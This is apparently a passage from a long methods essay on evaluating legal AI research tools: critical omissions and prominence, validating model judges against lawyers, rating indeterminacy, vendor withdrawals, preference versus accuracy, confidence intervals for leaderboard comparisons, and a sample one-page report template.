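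Making a model plan its answer helped more than telling it to be careful. In a harder version of the test, the assistant's notes described an anxious user who preferred short answers, and the user asked it to keep things simple. On average, 40% of answers then missed a critical fact. Telling the model never to drop such facts, and to say if details were missing, reduced this to 31%. Having the model list the essential points before it saw the user's preferences reduced it to 21%.

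These figures come from inexpensive models, and no domain expert checked the scenarios. Cahyono also had a model play the user and say what it would do after reading each answer. The model made harmful or uninformed plans 20–23% of the time in almost every condition, including those in which most answers omitted a warning. Cahyono attributes this to capable readers filling the gaps from their own knowledge. A worker who has never heard of the Minnesota ban can't do that, so a test of misleading answers needs human readers.

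### A procedure with a reader test

The evaluator starts by writing down the decision the reader faces, because which missing facts matter depends on that decision. For the Minnesota employee, it is whether to join the rival next month.

Two lawyers then separately list the facts that would change the decision, before they see any response. Cahyono describes a similar standard from Kim, Lee and Lee (2026), who count a fact as critical if removing it flips a reader's decision. To check the list, the evaluator can mix the critical facts with merely useful ones and ask a third lawyer to sort them. When Cahyono used a second model to do the sorting, it classified 752 of the 818 critical facts as critical. It also classified only 289 of the 400 draft scenarios as free of inaccurate or controversial items, so lists written by a model need careful checking.

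Next, the grader checks whether each fact is present and prominent. A fact is prominent if it appears in or beside the conclusion it limits. *Beyond Omission* (2026), which compares answers in Bengali and English, scores each critical point 1, 0.5 or 0 and records the reason for each 0. The reason matters because different faults need different remedies. In one of its cybersecurity questions, a response omitted one critical point and gave advice that contradicted another. Counting only omissions would have missed the contradiction.

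The last step is to ask readers a follow-up question about what they would do or what they now believe, such as "Could the former employer still have a valid claim?" The readers should resemble the tool's users and see only the user's question and the response. Asking them whether the answer was misleading wouldn't work, because they don't know what it left out. A second group, chosen at random, reads a version that clearly states the missing fact. Comparing the two groups' answers separates the effect of the omission from ordinary misreading, much as the honest buyers provided a baseline in Rogers and colleagues' experiment.

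The checklist is quick enough to use on every response. The reader test can cover a random sample and any responses on which the graders disagree. If readers reach the wrong conclusion about the main question, the evaluator should count this as an essential error and label the response "misleading". If the rubric already deducts points for the missing fact, the grader shouldn't deduct them again.

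What a tool leaves out can also depend on how expert the user seems. *IatroBench* (Cahyono, 2026), a test of omissions in medical answers, found that models gave less complete answers to laypeople than to physicians. An evaluator who writes every question in a lawyer's vocabulary may therefore underestimate how much a tool leaves out when a worker asks.

### Three versions of the Minnesota answer

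Suppose 300 people without legal training each read one of three responses to the Minnesota employee:

- The original has the three sentences quoted above.
- The clear version reads, "Minnesota's ban covers only noncompetes signed on or after July 1, 2023. You signed yours a month earlier, so your former employer may be able to enforce it."
- The long version begins with the original three sentences, continues for 300 words about other states and the history of the ban, and mentions the signing date rule in its last paragraph.

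The evaluator then asks whether the former employer could still have a valid claim. The correct answer is yes. In this invented example, the results are:

| Version | True sentences | Critical fact | Readers who wrongly answered "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All | Missing | 62 of 100 |
| Clear | All | Present and prominent | 14 of 100 |
| Long | All | Present but buried | 41 of 100 |

Checking each sentence separately can't distinguish these versions. The long version, which misled 41 readers, would pass a checklist that covered only whether the fact was present.

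The 14 errors on the clear version show how often people misread even a plain answer. The original misled 48 more readers in 100 than the clear version did (95% confidence interval 36 to 60), and the long version misled 27 more (15 to 39). With 20 readers per version and the same error rates, the interval for the original would run from about 22 to 74. A small test can therefore detect a badly misleading answer but can't measure a mild effect.

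There is no natural cutoff for how many extra errors make an answer misleading. The evaluator should choose one in advance, perhaps ten in 100, and publish the error rates so that readers can apply a different cutoff.

### What an answer may leave out

Every answer omits something, but not every omission makes an answer misleading under this standard. The Supreme Court drew the same limit for statements of opinion in *Omnicare*. In its example, a company says it believes a practice is legal without mentioning that one junior attorney had doubts, when six senior colleagues had approved it. That omission wouldn't make the opinion misleading, even if the junior attorney later proved right, because reasonable investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion.

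The list of critical facts keeps the standard narrow in the same way. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, tells its model not to treat a caveat as missing if it concerns an action the user didn't propose or a fact the user gave no sign of. This is a good default, but applying it strictly to legal questions goes too far. Workers often don't know which facts matter, so the partner in Minnesota might never mention that the noncompete came from an agreement to dissolve the business. If an exception is common enough among the tool's users, the answer should mention it or ask about it.

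An answer that misleads a worker may also be clear to an employment lawyer, who would check the signing date at once. Omnicare raised a similar objection, arguing that any inquiry into what an opinion implies would be "hopelessly amorphous". The Court answered that many legal rules depend on what a reasonable person would think, and that courts had applied such a test to misrepresentation for decades. An evaluator has an advantage over a court because it can ask real readers the follow-up question. It should report who the readers were and, if the tool serves both workers and lawyers, give separate results for each group.

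The strongest objection is that the rule rewards long caveats. Developers could respond to a checklist by adding every exception to every answer. Length does help with completeness. Cahyono found that a stored preference made answers 14 percentage points more likely to miss a critical fact, but only 3 points more likely when the answers were equally long. Still, a short answer can keep the important part. One model with a preference for brevity in its notes answered the generator question in 23 words and included a warning to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors. But it never mentioned carbon monoxide, and it recommended a covered porch, which is usually attached to the house.

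Requiring prominence removes some of the incentive to add caveats, as the long version of the Minnesota answer shows. The evaluator should also test answers for users to whom the exception doesn't apply. Suppose another employee signed on August 1, 2023, so the ban does cover the clause. If the answer includes the warning "many exceptions may apply", 45 in 100 readers might wrongly think the employer has a valid claim, compared with 12 in 100 who read a plain "no". The warning would then mislead 33 more readers in 100, so the evaluator should count it as misleading too.

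## Using a language model as the grader

Grading every response by hand takes more time than most experts have. Legal Research Bench has 413 questions with about nine criteria each, so grading 13 models once requires about 50,000 verdicts. A lawyer who spent a minute on each would need more than 800 hours. Drozdov and colleagues therefore used a *model judge*, a language model that grades other systems' responses.

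A model judge has an easier task than the tools it grades, because it receives the rubric or reference answer and only has to decide whether the response matches. But the same judge usually grades every response, so any bias it has affects all the scores. The evaluator should compare the judge's grades with those of experts before relying on them.

### Testing the judge against experts

The test has five steps:

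1. Sample responses from every tool, including bad answers and answers to contested questions. Leave out any responses that helped the evaluator write the judge's instructions.
2. Have at least four experts grade each response alone, with the same instructions as the judge and without seeing its grades.
3. Compare the judge and the experts on equal terms. With four experts, the evaluator can compare each one with the majority of the other three, then compare the judge with those same majorities.
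4. Count the criteria that the judge wrongly passed separately from those it wrongly failed, for each tool.
5. Decide which items people will still grade.

The judge should grade the sample several times, because model judges can score the same response differently from one run to the next, as Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* (2025). The evaluator should also repeat the whole test after changing the judge model or its instructions.

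### Why 87.4% may not beat 83.4%

Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three models grade 341 criteria, taken from 45 responses to 15 questions, to choose a judge for Legal Research Bench. The wrong passes and wrong failures below are shares of all 341 criteria, measured against the attorneys' majority verdict.

| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Wrong passes | Wrong failures | Criteria passed |
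|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | .715 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4% | .726 | 2.9% | 9.7% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | .708 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 60.7% |
| Attorneys | 83.4% | .644 | – | – | 67.7% (majority) |

All three models had higher agreement figures than the attorneys, but the figures don't appear to be directly comparable. The models' figures measure agreement with a majority of three attorneys, while the attorneys' figure appears to measure agreement between two individuals. A majority is easier to agree with because two attorneys can outvote the third one's mistake.

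Suppose every grader, human or model, is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently:

- Two attorneys agree if both are right or both are wrong: .9² + .1² = .82.
- The majority of three attorneys is right if at least two of them are: .9³ + 3 × .9² × .1 = .972.
- A judge agrees with that majority if both are right or both are wrong: .9 × .972 + .1 × .028 ≈ .88.

The judge is exactly as good as each attorney but appears six points better. By the same calculation, attorneys who agree with one another 83.4% of the time are each right about 91% of the time, and an equally good fourth attorney would match the majority about 89% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched it 87.4% of the time, which is slightly lower, but the sample is small enough that chance could explain the difference.

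Real mistakes are probably not independent, because some criteria are harder to grade than others. Counting disagreements avoids assuming independence. If pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, the three must have split two to one on about 85 of the 341 criteria. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the majority on about 43. If the attorneys were unanimous on fewer than 21 of those 43, GPT-5.4 agreed with individual attorneys more often than they agreed with one another, and if they were unanimous on more than 21, it agreed with them less often. Drozdov and colleagues don't report how many of the 43 were unanimous.

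They also describe the 83.4% in two ways. The text presents it as the attorneys' agreement with the majority, but the note to the table calls it pairwise agreement, and the appendix on calibration doesn't settle which is right. If attorneys matched a majority that included their own votes only 83.4% of the time, GPT-5.4 really did better than the attorneys. But the figure is more likely to be pairwise, because the note gives that as the reason the attorneys have no figures for wrong passes and wrong failures. If it were agreement with the majority, the attorneys would also have split on half of the criteria, which would be surprising in a benchmark limited to questions with agreed answers.

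GPT-5.4 and the attorney majority agreed on whether a response passed every criterion for 39 of 45 responses (86.7%, 95% confidence interval about 74% to 94%). The attorneys' figure was 87.9%, but comparing the two raises the same problem. The sampled responses also had only about 7.6 graded criteria each, versus a benchmark average of 9.4, and a longer rubric gives the judge more chances to fail a response that deserves to pass.

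### Wrong passes and wrong failures

Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its wrong passes and wrong failures were the most evenly balanced and its pass rate was closest to the attorneys'. This is a sensible way to choose a judge for all-pass scoring, where one wrongly failed criterion fails a perfect response. But the errors nearly cancel out only because the responses met about two-thirds of the criteria. The attorney majority passed about 231 criteria and failed about 110. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 24 of the 231 (10%) and wrongly passed about 19 of the 110 (17%).

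With the same error rates, the judge would overrate weak tools and underrate strong ones:

| Criteria the tool really meets | Criteria the judge would pass |
|---|---|
| 40% | 46% |
| 68% | 66% |
| 90% | 82% |

A real gap of 50 points between the weakest and strongest tools would shrink to 36. An evaluator who has measured both error rates can correct for this:

true share = (judge's pass rate − wrong-pass rate) ÷ (1 − wrong-pass rate − wrong-failure rate)

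The wrong-pass rate is the share of unmet criteria that the judge passes, and the wrong-failure rate is the share of met criteria that it fails. For the strongest tool, the calculation is (.824 − .173) ÷ (1 − .173 − .104) = .90.

The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every tool, but a judge might be more lenient with models from its own company. Drozdov and colleagues report no such leniency, since each judge agreed with the attorneys least often about its own company's models. However, leniency could also lower agreement, because if GPT-5.4 wrongly passed more criteria for other OpenAI models, it would agree with the attorneys less often about those models. To check for leniency, the evaluator needs to compare each judge's wrong-pass rates across companies' models.

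Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) tried to limit leniency in *LEXAM*, a benchmark based on law exams at the University of Zurich, by having three models grade each answer and keeping the lowest score. Of the judges they compared, GPT-4o was the most generous, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were stricter. Keeping the lowest score prevents one generous judge from raising a grade, but it also makes good answers more likely to fail, so the evaluator should take particular care to measure how often that happens.

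### Criteria with two reasonable grades

These calculations assume that each criterion has one correct grade. Suppose a rubric requires a response to explain why a court might refuse to enforce the sales manager's noncompete, and the response mentions the fifty-mile limit but barely explains why it matters. A lawyer grading it might find both "met" and "not met" reasonable but still have to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and proposes letting raters mark every grade they consider reasonable.

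This could change which judge an evaluator picks. Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 criteria have a clear grade, and the other 20 could reasonably be graded either way. The lawyers always grade those 20 "not met".

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on the 80 clear criteria | 0 | 10 |
| Choice on the 20 doubtful criteria | Met | Not met |
| Agreement when graders must choose one grade | 80% | 90% |
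| Agreement when graders mark every reasonable grade | 100% | 90% |

Ordinary validation would select judge B, which makes ten plain mistakes, over judge A, which makes none.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, ordinary validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those the new method selected. Performance means how well the judge did a later job, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many had a certain fault. In an earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) reported 34%, from a test of five models that rated toxic comments.

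Both figures are worst cases and depend partly on simulation. The datasets recorded only one choice per human rater, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose one grade would also have accepted the other. They could measure this directly for the model judges. Among summaries a judge rated as not fluent, the share it would also have accepted as "fluent" ranged from about 10% to 53%, depending on the judge. This is good evidence that models handle doubtful cases differently from one another, but it doesn't show how far they differ from people in general or lawyers in particular.

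The advice is still useful, and some of it takes little work. Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters how to handle doubtful cases, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option, which a legal rubric could call "arguable". If that isn't possible, experts can mark every reasonable grade. An evaluator who already has single grades can collect both a single grade and all reasonable grades for a small subset of items. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose judge models almost as well as with complete data.

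### Judges that seem better than people

Disputed items can also make a model judge seem better than the experts. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines this in software engineering, where researchers often combine several people's ratings into a *pooled label*, such as the median, and then measure how well a judge agrees with it.

In one dataset, six people had rated 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers write to describe changes to code. One rating, on a scale from 0 to 4, was for how well the message explained the reason for the change. On half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. Agreement on those 200 disputed messages, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was:

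| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the median of all six people | .63 |
| The six people with one another | .40 |
| Each person and the median of the other five | .57 |

The third row is the fair comparison between GPT-4 and people. GPT-4's lead there is .06, which is not statistically significant, although the first two rows make it look much better than people. GPT-4 still had a small but significant lead of .07 when He and colleagues compared it with one rater at a time.

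The way evaluators choose disputed items creates a second distortion. If they select items because the raters disagreed, those raters will necessarily show low agreement on them, but a judge that had no part in the selection need not. In a test on summaries of Java code, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to select the disputed summaries. The human "judge" had an apparent lead of .48 over the other raters, compared with only .26 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. A large lead on disputed items therefore doesn't prove that a model grades better than people.

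GPT-4 is an old model, but newer ones did not do consistently better. On all 400 commit messages, He and colleagues found:

| Judge | Describing the change | Explaining the reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .41 | .75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | .54 | .60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .47 | .64 |
| GPT-5.5 | .45 | .60 |
| One person, compared with the other five | .65 | .78 |

The newer models did better than GPT-4 on one criterion and worse on the other, and none matched a person on either. The researchers reused prompts from the original studies, so the newer models might do better with other instructions. Alpha is also lower when a judge is consistently stricter than people, even if it puts the messages in the same order. The results therefore don't show that the newer models understand the messages less well, but evaluators still need to validate a strong model before using it as a judge.

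Fan and colleagues fairly compared their combined language-model judge with three legal experts, and the judge did better. The experts scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10, and their scores differed by 1.95 points on average. For each expert in turn, the researchers checked whether the expert or the judge came closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The judge came closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert.

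This is good evidence that the judge could replace one of these experts on this kind of exam, but weaker evidence that it understood the law better. The experts' scores had a correlation of .70 but a weighted kappa of only .49. A consistent difference in strictness between graders lowers kappa but not correlation, so the experts probably applied different standards. A judge of moderate strictness would often come closer to the average of two experts for that reason alone.

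The models' scores differed most from the experts' on the answers the experts disagreed about most. Some of this is unavoidable, since no single score can be close to several scores that are far apart. The finding doesn't show that the models graded those answers worse than another expert would have. But a tool's score on contested questions depends heavily on who grades it, so we can learn little about those questions from an overall agreement rate.

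### High marks for failed exam papers

A judge may also miss serious legal errors in a well-written answer. One did so in the Polish exam mentioned earlier, giving at least 85 points out of 100 to three AI-written judgments that the examination committee failed. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, explain how they ran the test. They entered GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, in the 2025 exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates had two hours to analyze a case and write a judgment. GPT-4o then graded the models' judgments on eight criteria from the committee's official documents:

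| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions | 30 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 |
| Structure | 20 |
| Wording of the ruling, language and style (five criteria) | 20 |

Structure, wording, language and style are worth 40 points in total, so even with full marks for these, a score of 85 requires 45 of the 60 points for law and facts. GPT-4o must therefore have given generous marks for legal analysis that the committee found badly flawed. Karp and colleagues list incorrect citations of legal provisions and weak argument among the models' faults.

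The contrast with Legal Research Bench may come from the criteria. GPT-4o had to judge broad qualities worth up to 30 points each, while GPT-5.4 checked narrow yes-or-no criteria against a known answer. But GPT-5.4 is also a much newer model, so the two studies can't show how much the narrow criteria helped. Three judgments on one case are too few to estimate how much model judges usually inflate scores.

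An evaluator can check for this problem by adding some fluent, well-organized answers with a fatal legal error to the validation sample, such as a polished memo on the sales manager's noncompete that relies on an overruled decision. If the judge passes such answers, the evaluator shouldn't use it to grade legal conclusions, however high its average agreement with experts.

### Deciding what people should grade

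Validation shows how often a model grader makes mistakes but not which of its grades are wrong. He et al. recommend keeping human review for contested items, which is good advice for law too. Lawyers should grade the responses to every question on which the expert panel still disagreed after its second round.

For the remaining questions, the evaluator can use two language models from different companies as graders. A lawyer then grades any criterion where the two models' grades differ or where either model's grade changes between runs. The lawyer should also grade a random sample of the other criteria, because two models can make the same mistake.

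Suppose the judges grade 1,000 criteria and this process flags 120 of them. A lawyer then grades only 220 criteria, the 120 that were flagged and a random 100 of the other 880. The lawyer reverses five of the verdicts in the random sample. The best estimate is that 44 of the 880 verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 19 to 98. If all five were passes that should have been fails, the evaluator can lower the estimated number of passes among the 880 by 44.

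This correction assumes that the lawyer's grade is right, but in the NewsBench study the model was sometimes right and the expert wrong. The lawyer should therefore grade without seeing the model judges' verdicts or explanations. Where the lawyer's grade differs from theirs, a second lawyer should review both grades without knowing which came from a person. If the two lawyers still disagree after comparing their reasons, the evaluator should keep both grades and calculate the tool's score with each.

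## Comparing tools and reporting the result

Even when the grades are reliable, one tool can outscore another because the evaluator tested the two differently or happened to choose questions that suited the higher-scoring tool. Some published comparisons also measure something other than accuracy, such as which answer a professor would rather give a student.

### Giving every tool the same test

Evaluators should ask every tool the same questions within a few days. Identical wording may not make the test fair, since Lexis+ AI did better on LaborBench when researchers asked about three states at a time instead of 50. Evaluators should set up each product as its vendor recommends and publish the prompts and settings.

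The report should also give each tool's version and the date of each run. When Mart repeated a search, products with the same names returned different cases, and AI models change quickly. On Drozdov and colleagues' live leaderboard for Legal Research Bench, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 86 and 94 of the 208 test questions.

Graders shouldn't know which tool wrote a response, so the evaluator should remove product names and distinctive formatting. The same grader should score every tool's response to a given question, so that a strict grader affects all the tools equally. Length and style may still reveal the source, so the evaluator can check the blinding by asking graders afterwards to guess which tool wrote each response.

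Running the same questions repeatedly shows how often a user would get a different answer, but it makes the average score only slightly more precise. The *standard error* of a score is the typical gap between the measured score and the score the tool would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Suppose a tool always passes 30% of 413 questions, always fails 40%, and passes the remaining 30% half the time. Its standard error is 2.4 percentage points after one run and 2.1 after five. Running five times as many questions once each would reduce it to 1.1.

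### The Vals AI study of October 2025

In October 2025, Vals AI, the company behind Legal Research Bench, compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three AI legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 questions on US law with reference answers and sources. Lawyers from one US firm had two weeks to answer the same questions, using any research tool except generative AI.

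The company sent each question to each product at least three times in July 2025, though it doesn't explain how it combined the responses. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each anonymized response:

| Criterion | Points available | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 50% |
| Authority (relevant, valid sources) | 3 | 40% |
| Presentation | 2 | 10% |

The study averaged the graders' scores and sent only zeros to a third grader. This guards against unfairly harsh zeros but not unfairly generous scores. An average of 2 could mean that both graders gave 2, or that one gave 3 and the other 1.

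The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Counsel Stack came first on every criterion, but the four products were too close to rank with confidence. If a product's scores typically varied by 30 points from question to question, its standard error on 200 questions would be about two points. The legal products and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy, but the legal products led by six points on authority, which adds 2.4 points to the weighted score.

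Some of Vals AI's figures are inconsistent with its overall scores. It reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, with an average margin of 31 points where AI did better and 9 points where the lawyers did better. Those figures would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, but the published lead is five to nine points. The overall scores are safer to quote.

The 14-point drop on questions involving more than one jurisdiction is also uncertain because there were only 14 such questions. If average scores varied by 25 points between questions, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would be about zero to 28 points. ChatGPT showed no drop on these questions.

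One reference answer was out of date by the time of the test. It listed three states that, as of March 2025, required hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance, and it noted that Colorado's program would end on July 1. When the products answered in July, only two states still had such a law in effect. This would not have happened if the question had specified the date the answer should reflect.

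### Why the lawyers scored lower

Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost points because they wrote concisely and left out parts of the reference answers. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products but more partial credit, which fits that explanation. The scoring guide also required a response to cite at least the authorities in the reference answer, so a lawyer who cited only one case, even a sufficient one, could lose points.

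But some of the missing material mattered. The lawyers scored 18% on a question about whether the FTC has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers gave the general definition and one unhelpful case but didn't explain the exceptions, which a trade association would need to know. The law firms had also been told to supply a minimum correct answer, so an omission wasn't necessarily a matter of style. Marking each part of the reference answer as essential or optional, then regrading the responses, would show how much of the gap came from concision.

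The lawyers did better when a question depended on professional context. One question asked about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognized that it concerned securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered as if it were about real estate.

A human baseline is easy to overinterpret. LawNext reports that the lawyers took about 23 minutes per question on average. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* points out that they had no strong incentive to keep researching and apparently no supervising partner to send work back. The 69% therefore describes one firm's lawyers working under those conditions. A report should state the lawyers' experience, time limit, tools and pay. A firm deciding whether to buy a tool would learn more from a comparison of lawyers with and without it.

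### Vendors that withdraw

The three largest legal research providers are missing from the results. LawNext reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't enter and gave no reason. vLex entered its Vincent AI product but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise AI tools.

Vals AI let any vendor withdraw before publication. This probably encourages companies to take part, but it can inflate the published scores. Suppose eight products each had a true score of 75%, and the test measured it with a standard error of three points. If every vendor that scored below 75% on the test withdrew, the published scores would average about 77.4%.

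Vendors may withdraw for better reasons than a low score. Artificial Lawyer notes that some companies complain that their products have changed by the time results appear, but adds that every participant faces the same delay. It also suggests that a large company has more to lose from scoring slightly below a small one.

Thomson Reuters (2026) has since argued that scores based solely on yes-or-no criteria can hide failures, such as a real citation that doesn't support its point. A single total can hide such failures, but separate criteria for conclusions, omissions and sources would expose them. The company has a commercial interest in how buyers judge such tests.

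Evaluators should list the participants before testing starts. If a participant withdraws, evaluators should publish its name, the date it withdrew, and whether it had seen its score. They should also disclose their own business ties, as Vals AI did when it acknowledged that at least one participant was a customer.

### Three questions from law librarians

A small comparison in February 2025 did include the large providers. Three law librarians put three questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI, then presented the results to the Southern California Association of Law Libraries. LawNext reports that they assessed accuracy, depth, primary sources, secondary sources, format and options for follow-up.

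All three tools correctly gave ten days as the deadline for seeking permission for a certain kind of federal appeal. They disagreed about whether employees can sue under a California law on reproductive loss leave that had taken effect a year earlier. Lexis and Westlaw found no explicit right to sue, while Vincent found one by relying on a regulation that the others had missed. Mark Gediman, one of the librarians, declined to call either answer wrong, though he would have had to choose if the scorecard had allowed only "right" and "wrong".

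On the third question, all three tools gave the correct standard for reviewing a decision on whether to allow a class action. But Lexis left out the warning that a party denied a class action must appeal immediately. Westlaw included the warning in a list where a reader might overlook it, and Vincent put it in a section on exceptions. Lexis's omission has serious consequences, and the librarians caught it where a grader checking only the legal standard would not have.

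Three questions are useful for finding types of failure but not for estimating how often they happen. A tool that answers all three correctly could still have a true accuracy of about 30%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The librarians also ran the searches themselves, so the grading wasn't blind.

### Why preference is not accuracy

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked sixteen contract law professors to write short answers to questions that students might ask in office hours. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the same 40 questions at a similar length. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing which of two answers they would rather give a student. When the choice was between an AI answer and a human one, they chose the AI answer about 75% of the time.

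Stanford Law School titled its press release *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, but the professors judging the answers had to choose one of two even if both were wrong, so their choices didn't measure correctness. If two tools give wrong answers to the same 40 of 100 questions, both are 60% accurate, but one could still win 75 of the 100 comparisons by writing more clearly.

The result also depends on the human answers used for comparison. The professors aimed to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and were told not to do research. Those conditions are realistic for office hours, but we can learn little from them about how the models compare with a carefully researched answer. Each question's author had supplied a model answer, but the researchers used these to set the length of the AI answers, not to check accuracy.

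Judges could also flag an answer as harmful to learning. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of the professors' answers. The flag rate is closer to a measure of error and also favors the AI, but an answer can harm learning without being false, and a judge can miss a mistake.

Preference may be more useful on contested questions, where graders can't just check the conclusion. The AI's advantage was similar on questions the professors had labeled as having no clear answer. The judges often chose the same answer, which Salinas and colleagues take as evidence that they shared a professional standard. In contests between Gemini and a professor, the judges' agreement averaged about 77% on policy questions and 65% on hypothetical cases. But two judges choosing at random, each picking Gemini 76% of the time, would agree on about 63% of pairs, so the evidence for a shared standard is good for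 policy questions and weak for hypothetical cases.

Evaluators can report preference alongside error rates, as a measure of how well a tool argues. They should randomize the order of the answers and check whether longer ones win more often, because Nagl found that pairwise judges tend to favor answers for their position and length.

### Whether a three-point lead is real

Claude Opus 4.8 passed 42.9% of the 413 questions in Legal Research Bench, and GPT-5.5 passed 40.0%. The standard error of a pass rate is

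√(pass rate × (1 − pass rate) ÷ number of questions)

For Claude Opus 4.8, the standard error is √(.429 × .571 ÷ 413) ≈ .024, or 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 38% to 48%. For GPT-5.5, the interval runs from 35% to 45%.

The models may differ even though their intervals overlap. Because both answered the same questions, a paired comparison can use only those that one model passed and the other failed. Drozdov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, while GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Claude Opus 4.8 failed. If the models were equally good, each of those 91 questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 17% of the time. The evidence is therefore too weak to rank GPT-5.5 lower.

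Pairing makes the comparison more precise, reducing the standard error of the difference from 3.4 points to 2.3. The lead calculated from the paired counts is 3.1 points (one question more than the rounded pass rates imply), with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 7.7. An evaluator would need about 1,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference between two models like these.

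Drozdov and colleagues ran each question once and caution that their figures don't include variation between runs. But the standard error of 2.4 points already includes ordinary randomness in the answers, because that randomness affects which questions a model passes. The standard error leaves out anything that affects many questions at once, such as a search outage during the test.

### Results for newer models

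The top of the live leaderboard is even closer. On November 5, 2026, Drozdov and colleagues listed 91 models, including these:

| Model | Passed, of 208 | All-pass score | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 116 | 55.8% | $8.74 | 52 min |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 115 | 55.3% | $0.59 | 5 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | 115 | 55.3% | $6.76 | 31 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 115 | 55.3% | $23.06 | 57 min |
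| Claude Opus 5.5 | 105 | 50.5% | $23.61 | 112 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 48.1% | $21.61 | 77 min |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | 43.8% | $2.82 | 12 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82 | 39.4% | $10.58 | 25 min |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads by one question, and its standard error is 3.4 points, so the top four are effectively tied on accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1, however, costs 39 times as much per question as Muse Spark 1.3 Max. Progress since Claude Opus 4.8 is much clearer. Gemini 4 Carbon leads that model by 25 questions, which is about 2.5 standard errors even without pairing the results by question.

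The top score among 91 models is probably partly luck, so that model is likely to score lower on new questions. Luck matters more in categories with few questions. For example, six models tie for first on the 30 health questions, including GPT-5.6 Terra, which ranks 30th overall.

On November 17, OpenAI described an updated legal configuration of its model as "a top performer" on the benchmark in *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026). Four models scored within one question of each other, so several companies could use that phrase. Buyers would learn more from a score and the number of questions.

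Scores from different tests aren't comparable either. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 75.4% on the 262 questions in Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) but passed only four of the 11 immigration questions in Legal Research Bench. No whole number of correct answers out of 262 gives 75.4%, so that score probably includes partial credit.

### A one-page report

*From Process to Evidence* argues that lawyers need to know how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. It adds that existing studies of legal AI mostly cover only the first and use methods too different for their results to be compared. The template below covers all three and reports settled and contested questions separately. Its entries are all invented.

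| Test details | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tools | A (version 4.2) and B (version 7), vendors' recommended settings, prompts published |
| Dates | Answers as of November 2, 2026; all runs November 2–4 |
| Withdrawals | C withdrew on November 20 after seeing its score |
| Questions | 300 on employment law in five states: 240 settled and 60 still contested after the panel's second round |
| Runs | Three per question; results are from the first run unless stated |
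| Grading | Blind; two model judges, with lawyers grading all contested questions, all flagged criteria and a random sample of the rest |
| Judges' agreement with lawyers | Kappa .71; 12% of unmet criteria wrongly passed and 8% of met criteria wrongly failed |
| Human baseline | Six employment lawyers, 30 minutes per question, no AI: essential errors on 14 of 100 settled questions |
| Business ties | B's vendor is a client of the evaluator |

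The last column of the results gives B's rate minus A's in percentage points, with a paired 95% confidence interval. Tool A makes fewer essential errors. Tool B gives complete answers more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

| Settled questions (240) | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential errors (wrong, missing or misleading conclusion) | 24 (10.0%) | 42 (17.5%) | 7.5 (2.3 to 12.7) |
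| Refusals and technical failures, included above | 6 (2.5%) | 2 (0.8%) | −1.7 (−4.0 to 0.6) |
| Essential errors that a lawyer missed in a 15-minute check | 9 of 24 | 12 of 42 | – |
| Complete answers (every criterion met) | 96 (40.0%) | 108 (45.0%) | 5.0 (−1.7 to 11.7) |
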